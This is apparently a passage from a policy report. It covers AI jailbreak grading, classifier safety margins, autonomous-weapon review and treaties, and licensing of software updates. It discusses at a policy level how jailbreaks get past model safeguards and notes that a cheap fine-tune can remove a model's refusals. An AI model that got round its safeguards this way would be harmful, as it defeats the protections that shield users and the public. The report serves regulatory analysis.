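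No classifier sorts requests perfectly. A typical one scores each request for how dangerous it looks, and the provider chooses the score at which blocking begins. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic sets the threshold so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through, which means it also blocks requests that are only probably harmless. It calls this zone the *safety margin* and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

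The trade-off is steep because harmful requests are rare. In a hypothetical example, a model receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the provider can choose between two thresholds.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 950 | 995 |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 5 |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 0.5% | 5% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 4,995 | 49,950 |

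With the low threshold, the provider blocks about 1,000 extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stops. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a mistaken block does. Fable 5 users whose requests are blocked get a notice and an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8, so a mistaken block usually leaves them with a worse answer.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may get a request slightly past the boundary, but the requests closest to the boundary are probably harmless anyway. A more serious jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. At the end of June, Anthropic thought all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 were weak ones.

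The improved classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement did not include a figure for this increase, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tradeoff was a good one.

The 99% figure applies to only one technique, and an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic expects the few answers that get through won't be detailed enough to help an attacker. But weaker models could already do everything in Amazon's report, so the fix probably prevented very little harm and was worth making mainly because it helped end the dispute.

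Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing group, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's experts thought highly of the safeguards that the Commerce Secretary had considered inadequate.

### Grading a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published an early draft of a common scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no real concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores.

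| Axis | Question for the scorer | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the technique take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single flaw | Many kinds |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI does it take to turn it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
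| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is a CJS-0, however easy or well known it is, and the scoring stops there. Otherwise, the scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level, then can use judgement to raise it but never to lower it. The scorer might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if someone could combine the jailbreak with another.

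This one-way rule stops a company from lowering an embarrassing rating after adding up the scores. The company can still argue for low scores beforehand, and it would benefit most from a score of zero for capability gain. On Anthropic's account of Amazon's technique, it would probably rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's own scale. That is convenient for Anthropic, because this jailbreak got its models shut down. The criterion is still sensible, but someone other than the developer should score it.

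The first two axes cover how dangerous the jailbroken system is, and the last two cover how easily someone can reach it, much like a modification budget. Adding the four scores together can give a powerful technique that only one researcher knows about the same total as a weak one that is widely available online. The scorer can raise a level to help correct for this, but a regulator would learn more from the four separate scores than from the total.

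Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used logging program. Jailbreaking a model to find the flaw would have been serious when no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be a CJS-0 today, even though the model does the same thing, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

The comparison has shifted since June. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself. Anthropic had announced the first model able to do this, Mythos Preview, only five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. A jailbreak that gave Fable 5 users the same ability would therefore score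 lower now than in June.

That is the right result for deciding whether to restrict Fable 5, because an attacker could download GLM-5.3 instead. But the scale has the same ratchet problem as any test of marginal risk, so a regulator also needs to track what attackers can do with all available tools combined.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that organisations need a standard way to discuss severity when a security problem will never be fully solved. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is the security industry's scale for rating software flaws. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar rating for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, lists its criteria as capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's axes. The industry has moved quickly towards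 a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't bind any government. Under the terms of June 30, the Commerce Department could still reimpose its controls because of a jailbreak rated trivial on both Anthropic's scale and the Forum's.

### Responding to the next jailbreak

A regulator that can restrict hosted models could avoid most of what went wrong in June by working in this order:

1. Confirm the claim. The regulator gets the exact prompts and answers, reproduces the result on the current version of the model, and gives the provider the same evidence. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence from the government.
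2. Compare the result with available tools. Testers give the same task to weaker and freely downloadable models. For a handful of prompts this takes hours, and in June it would have answered the most important question.
3. Grade the jailbreak. An independent body scores it, with the provider's comments attached.
4. Allow time for repair. The deadline should depend on the grade, perhaps a few hours for a critical jailbreak and several weeks for a minor one. A provider that thinks no repair is necessary should have to explain why in writing and include its test results.
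5. Restrict the model only if repair fails. The regulator should begin with the affected kind of request or with unverified customers, and switch off the whole model last.

The provider can widen its safety margin or send every request of the affected kind to a weaker model while it fixes the jailbreak. In June this would have inconvenienced security professionals and programmers but left Fable 5 running for everyone else. Banning foreign users was a poor substitute because a jailbreak works equally well for Americans.

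The inequality used earlier to choose between rules can also help decide whether to switch a model off during the repair. Suppose a shutdown costs users $50 million a day and serious misuse would cause $10 billion in harm (both figures are invented). If the shutdown would prevent all the expected harm, it is worthwhile when the chance of serious misuse is above 0.5% a day. If it would prevent only 5%, because most attackers would switch to other models, the chance would have to be above 10% a day. The length of the repair doesn't affect the answer, because the cost and the expected harm both grow in proportion to it.

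This order would be too slow if attackers were already using a powerful jailbreak against hospitals or a power grid, or if someone had publicly posted a universal jailbreak, since thousands of people could copy it before the testers finished. Biology is the most worrying case, because a single successful attack might start an epidemic that fixing the model afterward could not stop. If the potential harm is $500 billion, the break-even chance in the same example falls to 0.01% a day, and no regulator could rule out a risk that small in an afternoon of testing.

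In those cases the regulator should restrict first and investigate while the restriction is in force. The regulator still needs credible evidence, such as a working demonstration, or a company could get a competitor shut down with an unsupported claim. The restriction should expire automatically after, say, three days unless the regulator confirms the jailbreak and publishes its grade. At $50 million a day, a false alarm would then cost $150 million, compared with $900 million for an 18-day shutdown.

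## Reviewing a weapon whose autonomy is set by software

Amazon's researchers had to get past Anthropic's safeguards to change what Fable 5 would do, but an army faces no such obstacle with its own drones because it has full access to them. If a drone waits for an operator's permission before each strike, the army can install an update that lets it strike without permission. The actor in the modification budget is then the weapon's owner, so a reviewer can't rely on cost or lack of skill to prevent the change to a more dangerous version.

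### What the Pentagon's directive says

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous one "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The 2023 version dropped the word "human" before "operator" in both definitions, but it defines an operator as a person, so the meaning barely changed.

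The first definition depends on what a weapon can do, and the second on what someone intends it to do. A drone fits both if it can choose its own targets but its owner plans to choose them.

The label affects whether senior officials must certify a weapon. The physicist Mark Gubrud (2015) explains that three of them must certify a new lethal autonomous weapon before the department funds its development, and again before fielding it. Semi-autonomous weapons need neither certification. The 2023 version kept this two-stage review, along with exemptions for some defensive weapons that an operator supervises.

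Suppose two units buy the same drone with the same software. The first unit's manual has an operator choose every target, while the second unit's manual has the crew release the drone over an area to select and attack targets itself. Only the first drone can count as semi-autonomous and skip the senior review. Testing the drones wouldn't reveal the difference, because it exists only in the manuals, much like a product's "intended purpose" under the EU AI Act.

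Under the 2012 directive, the classification of homing missiles depended partly on the crew's tactics. "Fire and forget" missiles were classed as semi-autonomous if those tactics made it likely that only the chosen targets would be in view when the missile's sensor switched on.

One rule in the 2012 version was easier to test. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not begin choosing new targets when it loses contact with its operator. A tester can cut the radio link and see whether it does, but the result applies only to the software installed during the test.

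### Gubrud's objection

Gubrud objects that a semi-autonomous weapon can have every technical ability of an autonomous one. It can search for targets, identify them, rank them and attack, as long as a person selects the targets. But the 2012 directive defined selection only as the determination that a target or a specific group of targets is to be engaged. It didn't specify whether an operator could select a target by name, type, location or behaviour. The operator can also make the selection before the weapon starts searching, which in practice means sending the weapon out to find the target.

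Gubrud's main example is the US Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. In the manufacturer's video, the missile avoids unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet and picks out one ship among several, without contact with a person. Gubrud asked officials whether the missile counted as autonomous and got no answer. A New York Times reporter later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

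He also says that if a weapon needs a person only to say "Go", someone could easily alter it to work without the command. He would call a weapon autonomous whenever it is operating without further human intervention, even if it is doing exactly what its operator wanted.

Paul Scharre, a principal author of the 2012 directive, and Michael Horowitz think this goes too far. They point to a German torpedo from the Second World War that steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. If that torpedo was autonomous, they argue, the whole debate is unnecessary. Gubrud replies that the debate is about future weapons, and that a treaty could list the existing types it doesn't ban.

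Gubrud is right that the directive's line gives little protection against a change of mind. His own definition is clearer, but it covers so many old weapons that most of the negotiation would be about which ones to exempt.

### Whether to change the definitions

In 2026 the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. That August, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* proposed keeping the three existing categories (autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous) and clarifying them in two places.

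First, the directive doesn't define how narrow a "specific target group" has to be. Its example, a particular formation of enemy tanks, suggests that "any armoured vehicle" would be too broad. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm would still count as semi-autonomous if it searched for them one by one. The Pentagon could settle such cases by making each target selection expire after a stated time, outside a stated area or when the group breaks up.

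The second is AI used before anyone fires a weapon. The company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. The definitions cover weapon systems, so it isn't clear where such an agent belongs.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the rest of the directive unchanged. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and the United States told the UN in 2016 that it had deliberately left this phrase vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while a drone operator may have an hour to study a building. Replacing "intended to" with "able to" would also send many familiar homing missiles for review by senior officials, who would probably approve them without much thought.

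But neither clarification answers Gubrud's objection. Just Security describes a weapon as autonomous if it is "able and authorized" to select and engage targets by itself, and an army can change that authorisation overnight. A modest amendment would require the senior review for any weapon whose crew could, without new software, switch it to choosing its own targets. Homing missiles with a preselected target could keep their exemption. The amended rule would still be a current-configuration rule, since it would cover only the modes already in the weapon.

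### Weapons that already have several modes

Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen surveyed autonomy in existing weapons for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2017. Their survey, *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, includes several weapons that can attack with or without an operator's approval.

Phalanx is a fast-firing gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft. Its crew can switch it between firing automatically and firing only when they decide. Later versions also have an infrared camera that lets an operator aim at small boats. Older versions lack the camera, so a software update can't give them this mode.

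Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, can also be switched between two modes. In one, an operator has to approve each launch. In the other, the system fires at whatever it classifies as a threat unless an operator stops it.

The Super aEgis II is a South Korean gun turret for guarding borders and bases. Its maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to fire by itself. Customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and then give the order to fire. SIPRI reported that all customers at the time used that mode. The fully autonomous mode remained available, so the main barrier to the turret firing by itself was the user's choice of setting.

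Both software and operating procedure limit the autonomy of Anduril's Altius drones. According to Just Security, the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator who supervises and can intervene. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator had to make the final decision on every target. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this restriction is in the software and how much is in the procedure.

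Weapons used in the war in Ukraine differ in how much they leave to a human operator. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones in Operation Spiderweb. Operators chose the final targets on their screens, but the drones could identify and rank targets themselves and keep flying after losing the radio signal. Russia's V2U, first deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. That assessment comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

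| Weapon | What separates the modes | How a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | A switch, and on older versions a missing camera | Try each setting and inspect the parts |
| Patriot | A switch | Try each setting |
| Super aEgis II | A software setting and a password | Try each setting and find out who has the password |
| Altius | Software and operating procedure, in unclear proportions | Test the software and read the procedures |
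| Spiderweb drones | An operator's choice of target | Cut the radio link before the operator has chosen |

A missing part is the most reliable barrier because somebody has to obtain it and install it. A switch is the least reliable, but a reviewer can hardly overlook the second mode. A drone with only one mode may look safer even if a download could add another.

### The legal review

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires countries to check new weapons before using them. Under *Article 36*, a country that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty doesn't prescribe a procedure. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published a guide in 2006, and a review of a drone along those lines would go roughly like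 this:

1. Decide whether the drone is new. A weapon that has already passed also counts if a modification changes how it works.
2. Describe the drone and its expected use, including its targets, its surroundings and the role of the operator. For a drone with several modes, the reviewers should describe each one.
3. Check for specific bans. Treaties ban blinding lasers, for example, and many countries have banned anti-personnel mines, but no treaty bans a weapon simply for being autonomous.
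4. Apply the general rules. A weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering, and its users must be able to direct it at a military target and limit its effects.
5. Test whether its users can follow the rules on attacks. They have to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. If the software does part of this work, the reviewers need to know how often it makes mistakes in realistic conditions.
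6. Approve the drone, reject it or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on using its autonomous mode near towns.

Step 2 determines whether the review covers every mode. Under the usual interpretation, reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use and don't have to foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost anything. That makes sense for a rifle, but it also lets an army leave out a mode it has no current plan to use, even if a soldier could turn that mode on in a minute. The review should therefore include every mode the crew can select without asking anyone. If the army wants to leave a mode out of the review, it should have the manufacturer remove that mode from the weapon.

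Aurel Sari raises the opposite problem in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a separate computer may check it, and whichever weapon is nearest may attack, and this combination can change from one attack to the next. If everything that could contribute to an attack counts as part of the weapon, a country may have to review sensors and software that aren't weapons. A reviewer could define a few standard combinations and require a new review for any other.

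Each country also conducts its own Article 36 reviews and seldom publishes the results. Turkey and the United States never joined the protocol, although US policy requires legal reviews.

### Which updates reopen the review

Under the 2023 directive, a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon generally doesn't need another senior review unless changes to its algorithms, intended missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures fundamentally alter the weapon. Smaller software changes still require tests to confirm that the safety features work.

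The list is sensible, but an engineer has to judge what "fundamentally" means. A bug fix for a drone's camera clearly needs only the routine tests. An update that lets the drone recognise ambulances as well as tanks could greatly reduce civilian deaths or, if it worked badly, increase them, yet it might seem just as routine as the bug fix.

An update that lets a semi-autonomous drone choose its own targets is easier to classify. It creates an autonomous weapon, which needs the senior review unless an exemption applies. A drone that already has this ability is a harder case, because a commander can change its intended use by changing the manual. The drone should then go to review, but no new software would alert anyone, so the department would have to monitor its manuals as carefully as its code.

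The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), has a simpler trigger for review. It would have countries review any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. The draft also says that a weapon shouldn't be able to significantly change its own mission limits without a person's involvement, including by learning during the mission. Without that second rule, a weapon could in effect update itself after passing its review.

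### Three ways to write a treaty

A treaty could ban weapons that can choose targets, ban using them to do so, or require human control however the weapons are built. Suppose an army has 10,000 small drones with explosives, cameras and software that recognises military vehicles. Each drone waits for an operator's approval before attacking, but an update that takes ten minutes per drone would remove the need for approval. The three treaties would treat these drones differently.

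If the treaty bans the ability but applies only to current configurations, the drones are legal until the army installs the update. An inspector could copy the software from a sample of drones and compare it with an approved version. The comparison is simple because a computer can reduce each version to a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. But the army could install the update as soon as the inspector left, and satellites, which could monitor missile silos under SALT II, could not detect it.

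If the treaty covers whatever a drone can be changed into, the drones are illegal from the start. So are most other armed drones with a camera and a good enough processor, unless the treaty limits how much modification work counts. Even a limit of one engineer working for one day would include a ten-minute update. The army could comply by removing the processor, which an inspector could verify by opening the drone. Many armies would refuse, because the processor also helps a drone stay on course when the enemy jams its radio.

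**A ban on use** lets the army own the drones and even install the update. The army breaks the treaty only when a drone attacks a target that no person chose. The army gives up very little in peacetime, so more countries might sign. But the drone blows itself up when it attacks, so an inspector has to work out afterward whether it chose the target itself. The wreckage might show that the drone was able to choose a target, but it would seldom show that the drone had done so.

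The Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, shows how hard it is to review a weapon whose autonomy is set by software. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its possible autonomous use against retreating forces in Libya. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputed that and said a human operator was meant to carry out its precision strikes.

**A requirement for human control** concerns what people did before and during the attack. The drones comply if an operator approves each target, and the updated ones might also comply if the army limits where and when they can fly and what they can attack. The December 2025 draft lists such limits, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It also calls for a way to deactivate the weapon in time.

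Countries can claim to have control while meaning very different things by it. Gubrud would require an accountable operator to take a deliberate action for each decision to attack, and would require an encrypted record of that decision and the data behind it. The operator's equipment could store the image, the time and the command, then add a digital signature that reveals any later tampering. The record should be kept on the ground because the drone won't survive the attack.

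An inspector could then check a random sample of strikes. If the army broke the rule in 2% of them, a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one violation (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and a sample of 30 a 45% chance. This works only if the inspector has a complete list of strikes and treats a missing record as a violation. Armies would be reluctant to hand over either the list or the images in wartime. Somebody could also press the button without first looking at the picture, and the record would still be valid.

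| Treaty | Before the update | After the update, unused | After an attack without approval | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on ability, current configuration | Legal | Illegal | Illegal | The software on every drone, repeatedly |
| Ban on ability, attainable configuration | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | The hardware and a modification budget |
| Ban on use | Legal | Legal | Illegal | Evidence from the attack |
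| Human control | Legal if operators control it | Legal | Depends on other limits | Signed records and a list of strikes |

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) combines elements of these designs. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that are "designed or used" to target people, and limiting the others to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus that briefly carried soldiers wouldn't be a permitted target, because it might be back in civilian use by the time the weapon struck.

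This gives an inspector something more specific to check, namely whether the drone's software can recognise people as targets. But an update could also add people to the list, and the ICRC itself warns that armies and armed groups may modify or misuse such weapons. The words "or used" would at least make the updated drone illegal once someone used it to target people.

For drones like these, the most promising option is to require human control with signed records. This doesn't depend on the software staying the same, and an army that cheats carelessly will leave evidence. A ban on ability is more useful where the ability needs distinctive hardware that an inspector can see.

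### The definition that countries agreed in September

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member countries and decides by consensus. On September 4, 2026, after three years of work, the convention's expert group adopted a list of elements for a possible agreement. Earlier that day, Le Poidevin (2026) had reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition might prevent any deal.

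The group's definition covers combinations of weapons and technology that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. India had wanted to define these weapons by what they were "designed to" do. Ireland called that a loophole, and Mexico said it would leave out a whole range of weapons, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

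Before the group adopted the definition, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained in another United Nations transcript that it doesn't depend on a weapon's purpose or main function, and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing." This is almost the reverse of the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category. His explanation doesn't settle whether a weapon is "capable" of something it could do only after an update, so countries can still disagree about the 10,000 drones.

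The definition also has an exception for a weapon used against a specific target or group of targets that the people responsible for the attack have determined. The chair explained that they must have identified the group themselves, such as a particular formation. Choosing a category and letting the weapon find members of it isn't enough. On this reading, a drone with two modes might move in and out of the definition depending on whether an operator picks its target.

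Ireland also worried about time, because an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon keeps searching, as in Just Security's example of the scattered tanks. Czechia had the opposite concern, that a broad definition could cover missile defences and other systems that must react very quickly to protect people. It wanted the definition to depend on what people and machines each do in a given situation, not only on the technology.

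The rules attached to the definition became weaker during the talks. The December draft included a paragraph against manufacturing or acquiring weapons that couldn't comply with the laws of war. The chair removed a later version of that paragraph. In a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would dilute existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the draft as a basis for agreement.

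Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the final text no longer mentioned design and development, or the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It partly blames Russia and the United States for these cuts. The UN group defined autonomous weapons by what they can do, but dropped much of the text about how countries should build them. Rules on design could do the most to prevent an army from later changing a weapon with software.

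### What happened in November

The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with these elements. By its midpoint, 98 countries supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 countries in favour of negotiations.

The main positions differed widely. The Russian, British, Chinese and Austrian positions in the table come from a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey stated its position at the expert group's last session.

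| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiate a protocol, since more discussion won't settle the open questions |
| Russia | No convincing reason for new restrictions, and each country should choose its own form of human control |
| United States | Against a mandate to negotiate a binding ban |
| Turkey | No legally binding agreement, and no duty of constant direct human control |
| China | A next step that all members can accept |
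| United Kingdom | A new mandate that builds on the September report and keeps the work in the CCW |

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year. The push failed on November 21 after an all-night session. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Guardian report, attributes the failure to Russian objections. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss news report that also names the United States among the opponents.

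The members agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expects the work to establish which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which ones countries could regulate. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, while the Stop Killer Robots campaign called it "watered-down". The campaign's description is more accurate, because the instrument may have no legal force and any one of the 128 members can still block it.

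Until those two years are over, the 10,000 drones are subject only to the existing laws of war and whatever review their owner chooses to carry out. A country that wants to show restraint could, without waiting for the others, publish its rule on which updates reopen a weapons review, as the United States has done, and commit to reviewing every mode its crews can switch on.

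## Licensing a product that will be updated

Companies that sell medical devices or cars often need an outside regulator's approval, whereas an army decides for itself which software updates require its drones to be reviewed again. A licence usually approves one version of a product. To handle later versions, some regulators approve planned changes in advance, some require a new assessment after a large change, some supervise how the company makes its updates, and some rely on what the maker says the product is designed to do.

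### Approving planned changes in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices above the lowest risk class before they go on sale. If a later change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, the maker normally has to apply again. This requirement works for a hip implant, but not for software that its maker retrains every few months.

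In 2022 Congress let makers submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the original application. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new application for each one. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises:

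- The maker describes the planned changes, specifically enough that somebody can test each one.
- It sets out how it will develop, test and introduce them. This includes where the new data comes from, how it will retrain the software, which scores count as a pass and how the update will reach users.
- It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination, and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.

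An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps nurses and other non-specialists take ultrasound pictures of the heart. It gives instructions for moving the probe and estimates whether the picture is good enough for a cardiologist to read. In one study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and in 98.8% of them the pictures were good enough to judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber.

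The agency authorised Caption Guidance in February 2020 together with a plan for future changes. Its conditions for this type of device require the maker to specify how large a change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and to set the measures and pass marks for testing smaller changes.

Suppose such a plan let the maker retrain the picture-quality estimate on new scans, as long as it still agreed with expert readers at least 95% of the time (an invented figure). The maker could send a retrained version that scored 96% to hospitals straight away, but would have to keep the old version if the new one scored 94%. The plan wouldn't cover a change that let the software diagnose heart failure, because that is a new medical use.

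Under the ordinary test, a change outside the plan needs a new application only if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker could still move a button on the screen without one, for example. According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios for deciding whether a change needs an application. A maker that skips a required application is selling the device illegally.

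The agency authorises many devices because they are about as safe and effective as an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, Congress requires the new device's maker to compare its product with the version the agency reviewed, so a series of planned changes can't become the new baseline.

This works because a cardiologist can say in advance what a good picture looks like. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything that retraining might alter, but a plan could still cover routine changes, such as adjusting a filter or retraining for one narrow task, if each new version also had to pass fixed tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

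### Reassessing after a large change

The EU AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A *substantial modification* is a change after the system goes on sale that its provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Once those requirements apply, a substantially modified system will need a new assessment. A customer who substantially modifies a system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

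Suppose the provider retrains the ranking software on recent applications, and it becomes much less accurate for older applicants. If the provider hadn't planned for this, the change would probably count as substantial, because accuracy is one of the requirements. Moving the software to faster servers wouldn't. The definition depends on what a change does, so even a one-line edit can be substantial.

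For general-purpose models, the guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July 2025 rely mostly on the size of the modification. As a rule of thumb, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

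For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the trigger is 10^25 operations. A fine-tune of 10^22 operations uses about 0.03% of the original training compute, or a thousandth of the trigger. The costs below assume chips that rent for $4 an hour and do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Modification | Operations | Share of original | Approximate cost | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
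| Small fine-tune that removes refusals | 7 × 10^19 | 0.0002% | $200 | No |
| Larger fine-tune that also teaches hacking | 10^22 | 0.03% | $28,000 | No |
| Training run that just reaches the trigger | 10^25 | 33% | $28 million | Only if it uses any more |

Someone could remove all the model's refusals and stay far below the trigger. The trigger also rises with the computation used to train the original model, so people can modify a larger model more before they become its provider. If this model had taken only 3 × 10^23 operations to train, the trigger would be 10^23, a hundredth of what it is now.

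A lawyer could argue that removing a dangerous model's safeguards significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute that takes. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) supports this reading to some extent, because it describes a case-by-case assessment in which exceeding the one-third compute threshold merely creates a presumption. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third, and most companies would reasonably rely on that.

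A modifier may not know how much compute the original model took, or be able to estimate it. According to the law firm Freshfields, the trigger for a model with systemic risk is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In the example, this is stricter than the true trigger, so the modifier benefits from finding out the real figure.

None of this applies to the original provider. However much further training the provider does, the result is still the same model under the Act, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The provider's duties last for the model's whole life, so further training doesn't end them.

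The one-third test achieves the Commission's main aim of sparing thousands of small companies the paperwork required of a frontier developer, but it can't identify the modifications that matter most for safety.

### Approving the update process

Carmakers may send out dozens of software updates over a car's life, and no authority could test them all. Under UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, the authority instead approves the carmaker's procedures for managing updates. The European Union has applied the regulation to all new cars since July 2024.

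The carmaker needs a certificate for its *software update management system*, which covers its procedures, records and security. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can check at any time whether the company still follows the procedures. For each update, the carmaker has to:

1. record the software versions before and after the update
2. identify the cars that will get it and confirm that it suits their hardware and other software
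3. check whether it affects any feature that the authority has approved, such as the brakes, or adds functions that the car didn't have at approval
4. check whether it affects safety in any other way
5. protect it against tampering and tell the owner what it changes
6. make sure that if a wireless update fails, the car goes back to the old version or into a safe state

If an update changes an approved feature in a way that affects the approval, the carmaker must go back to the authority. Otherwise it can release the update without asking.

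Software can greatly change a car's basic performance. In 2018 the American magazine Consumer Reports found that a Tesla Model 3 needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour. Tesla changed the braking software remotely, and in a second test the same car stopped in 133 feet. A faulty update could just as easily have made the braking worse. Under Regulation 156, a carmaker has to check for such effects before releasing an update.

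The weak point is that the carmaker classifies its own updates. Suppose it sends out 40 updates in three years and wrongly decides that two don't need approval. An authority that examines 10 of the 40 at random has a 44% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. Examining 20 raises the chance to 76%.

This approach would suit a hosted model, whose provider makes frequent changes and keeps records of them. Regulation 156 gives the software behind each approved feature an identification number, which changes when an update affects the approval. This detail is especially worth copying, because customers of a hosted model could use a similar number to find out when its safety-relevant behaviour has changed.

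### Going by the maker's stated design

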